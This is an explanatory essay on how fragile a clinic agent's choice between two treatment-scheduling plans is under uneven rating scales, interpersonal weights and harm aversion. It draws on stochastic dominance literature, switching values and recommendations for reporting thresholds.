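A therefore beats B only if the gap between 6 and 9 is larger than the gap between 3 and 5. If the points on the scale are equally spaced, the first gap is 3 points and the second is 2.

The formula that Kaiser and Lepinteur use to find the most equal steps that reverse a survey result also works for a choice between two options. For each of the ten single steps on the scale, let d be the number of patients A puts above that step minus the number B does. It is −1 for the two steps between 3 and 5, +1 for the three steps between 6 and 9, and 0 for the other five. These numbers add up to 1, which is A's lead. Their variance is 5/10 − (1/10)² = 0.49. The non-linearity cost C, which is 0 for equal steps and 1 if a single step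 covers the whole range, then has to reach

C* = 1 / (10 × √(9 × 0.49)) = 1/21 ≈ 0.048

On the scale that produces this tie, each step from 3 to 5 has size 1.22, each step from 6 to 9 has size 0.82, and every other step has size 1.02. The two steps from 3 to 5 are together worth as much as the three from 6 to 9.

A's lead over doing nothing is 2 points. Here d is −1 for the step from 3 to 4 and +1 for the three steps between 6 and 9, with a variance of 4/10 − (2/10)² = 0.36. The tie comes at

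C* = 2 / (10 × √(9 × 0.36)) = 2/18 ≈ 0.11

when the step from 3 to 4 is three times as large as each step between 6 and 9.

Both values are below the range of 0.15 to 0.20 that Kaiser and Lepinteur found plausible for life satisfaction. In their regression on 1.2 million Americans, the link between education and life evaluation reverses sign only when C reaches 0.34. A's lead is much more fragile than that link, even if the agent's scores are as evenly spaced as people's ratings of their own lives.

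However, a plausible C doesn't make a reversal likely. C measures how uneven the steps are but not where the large ones lie. Kaiser and Lepinteur designed it this way because they had no evidence about the shape of the unevenness. If the steps get larger towards the top, A's lead over B grows. If the unevenness is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, B comes out ahead on only about a fifth of the scales with a C of 0.174, the average in their survey.

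### Bounds over a set of allowed scales

We can also decide which scales to allow and then calculate the best and worst result for each option. Kaiser and Lepinteur point out that a limit on C produces such a range. If we keep the ends of the scale at 0 and 10, A's lead over B can be anywhere from 1 − 21C to 1 + 21C, as long as C is no higher than about 0.21. Above that, the formula would require some steps to be negative. The table shows the ranges if we allow any C up to 0.15.

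| Comparison | Equal steps | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A against doing nothing | +2 | −0.7 to +4.7 |
| B against doing nothing | +1 | just above 0 to +2.35 |
| A against B | +1 | −2.15 to +4.15 |

The bottom row needs its own calculation because subtracting B's range from A's would combine A's value on one scale with B's value on another. The result, −3.05 to +4.7, would be too wide. A system that stores only a range for each option can therefore miss rankings that hold on every allowed scale.

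### Units, harm aversion and the number of patients

Now suppose the steps are equal, but a point of Ben's is worth r points of Ana's. Measured in Ana's points, A has a total impact of 3 − r and B has a total impact of r, so A's total is lower than B's if r is above 1.5. This could easily happen if the levels come from the patients' own ratings, because people use rating scales differently.

We don't need to know r exactly. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, proposed a middle position between the two extremes he said economists had considered, full comparability of welfare between people and none at all. He allows a range of weights and ranks one option above another only if its weighted sum is higher throughout the range. If we are confident that r lies between 0.5 and 2, A beats doing nothing by at least 1 point, but A and B remain unranked. Narrowing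 the range to between 0.8 and 1.25 would also put A ahead of B.

Harm aversion can also change the choice. If the agent subtracts λ times the harm from the total impact, A scores 2 − λ and B scores 1, so the agent chooses B once λ is above 1. When λ is 1, each point Ben loses counts twice as much as a point someone gains. This threshold depends on the baseline. If plan A were already the published schedule, switching to B would harm Ana by 3 points and help Ben by 2, so the agent would keep A at any value of λ.

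The number of patients doesn't affect the ranking, provided that the agent counts the same people under every option. With three patients, the mean impact is 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. If the agent adds 97 patients whom neither plan affects, the means fall to 0.02 and 0.01, but A is still ahead and the value of C that produces a tie is still 0.048. If the agent averaged only over the people each plan affects, A and B would tie at +1, because A affects two people and B affects one. Medians also depend on who is counted. If the 97 additional patients are all at level 7, the median is 7 under every option.

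### Small changes that add up

Testing one assumption at a time can make a choice look safer than it is. Let q be the size of each step between 3 and 5 divided by the size of each step between 6 and 9. With all three changes together, A beats B if

q × r × (2 + λ) < 3

If only one of the three changes, the threshold is 1.5 for q or r and 1 for λ. But if q and r are both 1.1 and λ is 0.5, the left side is about 3.03 and B ranks higher, although each change on its own would leave A well ahead.

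British government economists call a threshold of this kind a switching value. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an invented project has an initial cost of £2 million and would stop being worthwhile if that cost rose to £2.582 million. If equipment costs are 40 percent higher than expected, which is the worst scenario the guidance considers for equipment, the switching value for the initial cost falls to £2.432 million. A switching value therefore depends on the values assumed for the other inputs, and a report should state them.

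### Reporting a fragile choice

Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend reporting, for each important result, whether any relabelling can reverse it and how uneven the steps would have to be. The clinic's agent could also report whether changing its other assumptions would reverse its decision, and how large the changes would have to be.

| Assumption | Value used | A ties with B | A ties with doing nothing |
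|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of the steps (C) | 0 | 0.048 | 0.11 |
| Size of steps at 3–5 relative to steps at 6–9 (q) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Worth of Ben's point in Ana's points (r) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Harm aversion (λ) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The report should add that B beats doing nothing under every assumption in the table, that A harms Ben, and that smaller changes to several assumptions at once can also reverse the choice between A and B. Such a report is more useful to a clinic manager than "A scores 2 and B scores 1", because it shows which judgements the recommendation depends on. The thresholds for q and r are probably easier to discuss than C, which few people other than researchers could interpret.

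### What to do when a choice is fragile

The clinic can start by gathering the missing judgement. It doesn't have to measure the whole scale, because the choice between A and B depends on a single comparison, at least if λ is zero. Someone has to judge, from descriptions without numbers, whether Ana's improvement from 6 to 9 is larger than Ben's from 3 to 5. If several people independently say it is, this supports A on both spacing and units, even though nobody has worked out q or r.

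*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for using such answers and applies it to programs that sort data into categories. To rank above another, an option needs a higher average only on the scales that fit both the order of the outcomes and the known comparisons between steps. Each new comparison rules out some scales, so more options can be ranked. If the evidence is still unclear, the method leaves options unranked. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) similarly combines experts' answers about particular gambles with general restrictions, such as a limit on how steeply the scale can rise.

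If there is no time to ask, the agent can choose B, which is better than doing nothing on every allowed scale. For any C up to 0.15, B's worst result compared with doing nothing is just above zero, and A's is −0.7. But a cautious rule that minimises the largest possible regret would choose A, because choosing A gives up at most 2.15 points compared with B, while choosing B could give up as much as 4.15 compared with A. Since cautious rules disagree, avoiding harm is a better reason for choosing B than caution about the scale.

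The agent might also look for another plan, such as one that leaves Ana at 8, Ben at 5 and Chloe at 8. That plan would beat B under any relabelling and would harm nobody.

If the choice still depends on an ethical judgement, the clinic should state that judgement openly. For example, it could say that it chose B because it counts a loss more than twice as heavily as an equal gain. This is a real reason only if the clinic would apply the same rule to other cases. If it picks λ after seeing which plan wins, the formula adds nothing to the decision.

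### Whether full robustness asks too much

A common objection is that a test allowing every relabelling leaves too many options unranked, including some that almost everyone would rank. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, compare one dollar for certain with a gamble that has a 99 percent chance of paying a million dollars and a 1 percent chance of paying nothing. The gamble doesn't stochastically dominate the dollar, because it might pay less. Someone who got no benefit from money beyond the first dollar would prefer the dollar. Leshno and Levy doubt that any such person exists and see no reason to let that possibility block the ranking.

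Leshno and Levy's solution is to limit how unequal the steps can be. In the clinic, A and B have different numbers of patients above five of the ten steps, and two of these five differences count against A, so the share against A is ε = 2/5. Leshno and Levy proved that an option with a share of ε against it has at least as high an average as the alternative on every scale whose largest step is no more than 1/ε − 1 times the smallest. This limit is 1.5 for A against B. For A against doing nothing, ε is 1/4 and the limit is 3. A later paper, *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, found a counterexample to their related theorem for people who dislike risk, but this calculation doesn't use that theorem.

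A's lead is safer than these limits suggest, because large steps near the top help A and only large steps lower down threaten its lead. It is enough that no step between 3 and 5 is more than 1.5 times as large as any step between 6 and 9. *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (2026) describes similar one-directional rules, but they limit how much larger the higher steps can be.

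Limits of this kind restore many rankings. Kaiser and Lepinteur rechecked published wellbeing research and found that restricting C to plausible values more than halved the share of estimates whose sign they could reverse. Choosing the limit is difficult. Leshno and Levy accept that ε is subjective and suggest an experiment in which researchers raise the top prize of a gamble until, say, 95 percent of people choose it. This could show which risks people accept, but a clinic would still need evidence about the steps on its own scale.

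*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that it is hard to find one threshold that ranks several models consistently. It therefore compares each model with all the others and ranks first the model with the lowest share against it. If we apply this idea to the clinic by averaging the shares against each option, the ranking of A and B depends on whether doing nothing is on the list, even though nobody should choose it. With doing nothing included, A has (0.4 + 0.25)/2 = 0.325 and B has (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, so B comes first. Without it, A has 0.4 and B has 0.6, so A comes first.

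It seems better to report the threshold and let readers judge it. *Almost Dominance* (Song and Sun, 2023) estimates the smallest ε at which one distribution comes out ahead of another, with a confidence interval, and applies a version of this method to UK incomes. A reader who thinks that low steps could be twice as large as high ones can use the reported thresholds to see that A is still better than doing nothing but may not be better than B.

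An incomplete ranking can also be enough to act on. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, argue that a complete ranking is often too much to demand in practice, for example in a pandemic, when people disagree about how much inequality matters. The clinic's agent can rule out doing nothing without settling any dispute about the scale, and then ask a person to choose between A and B.
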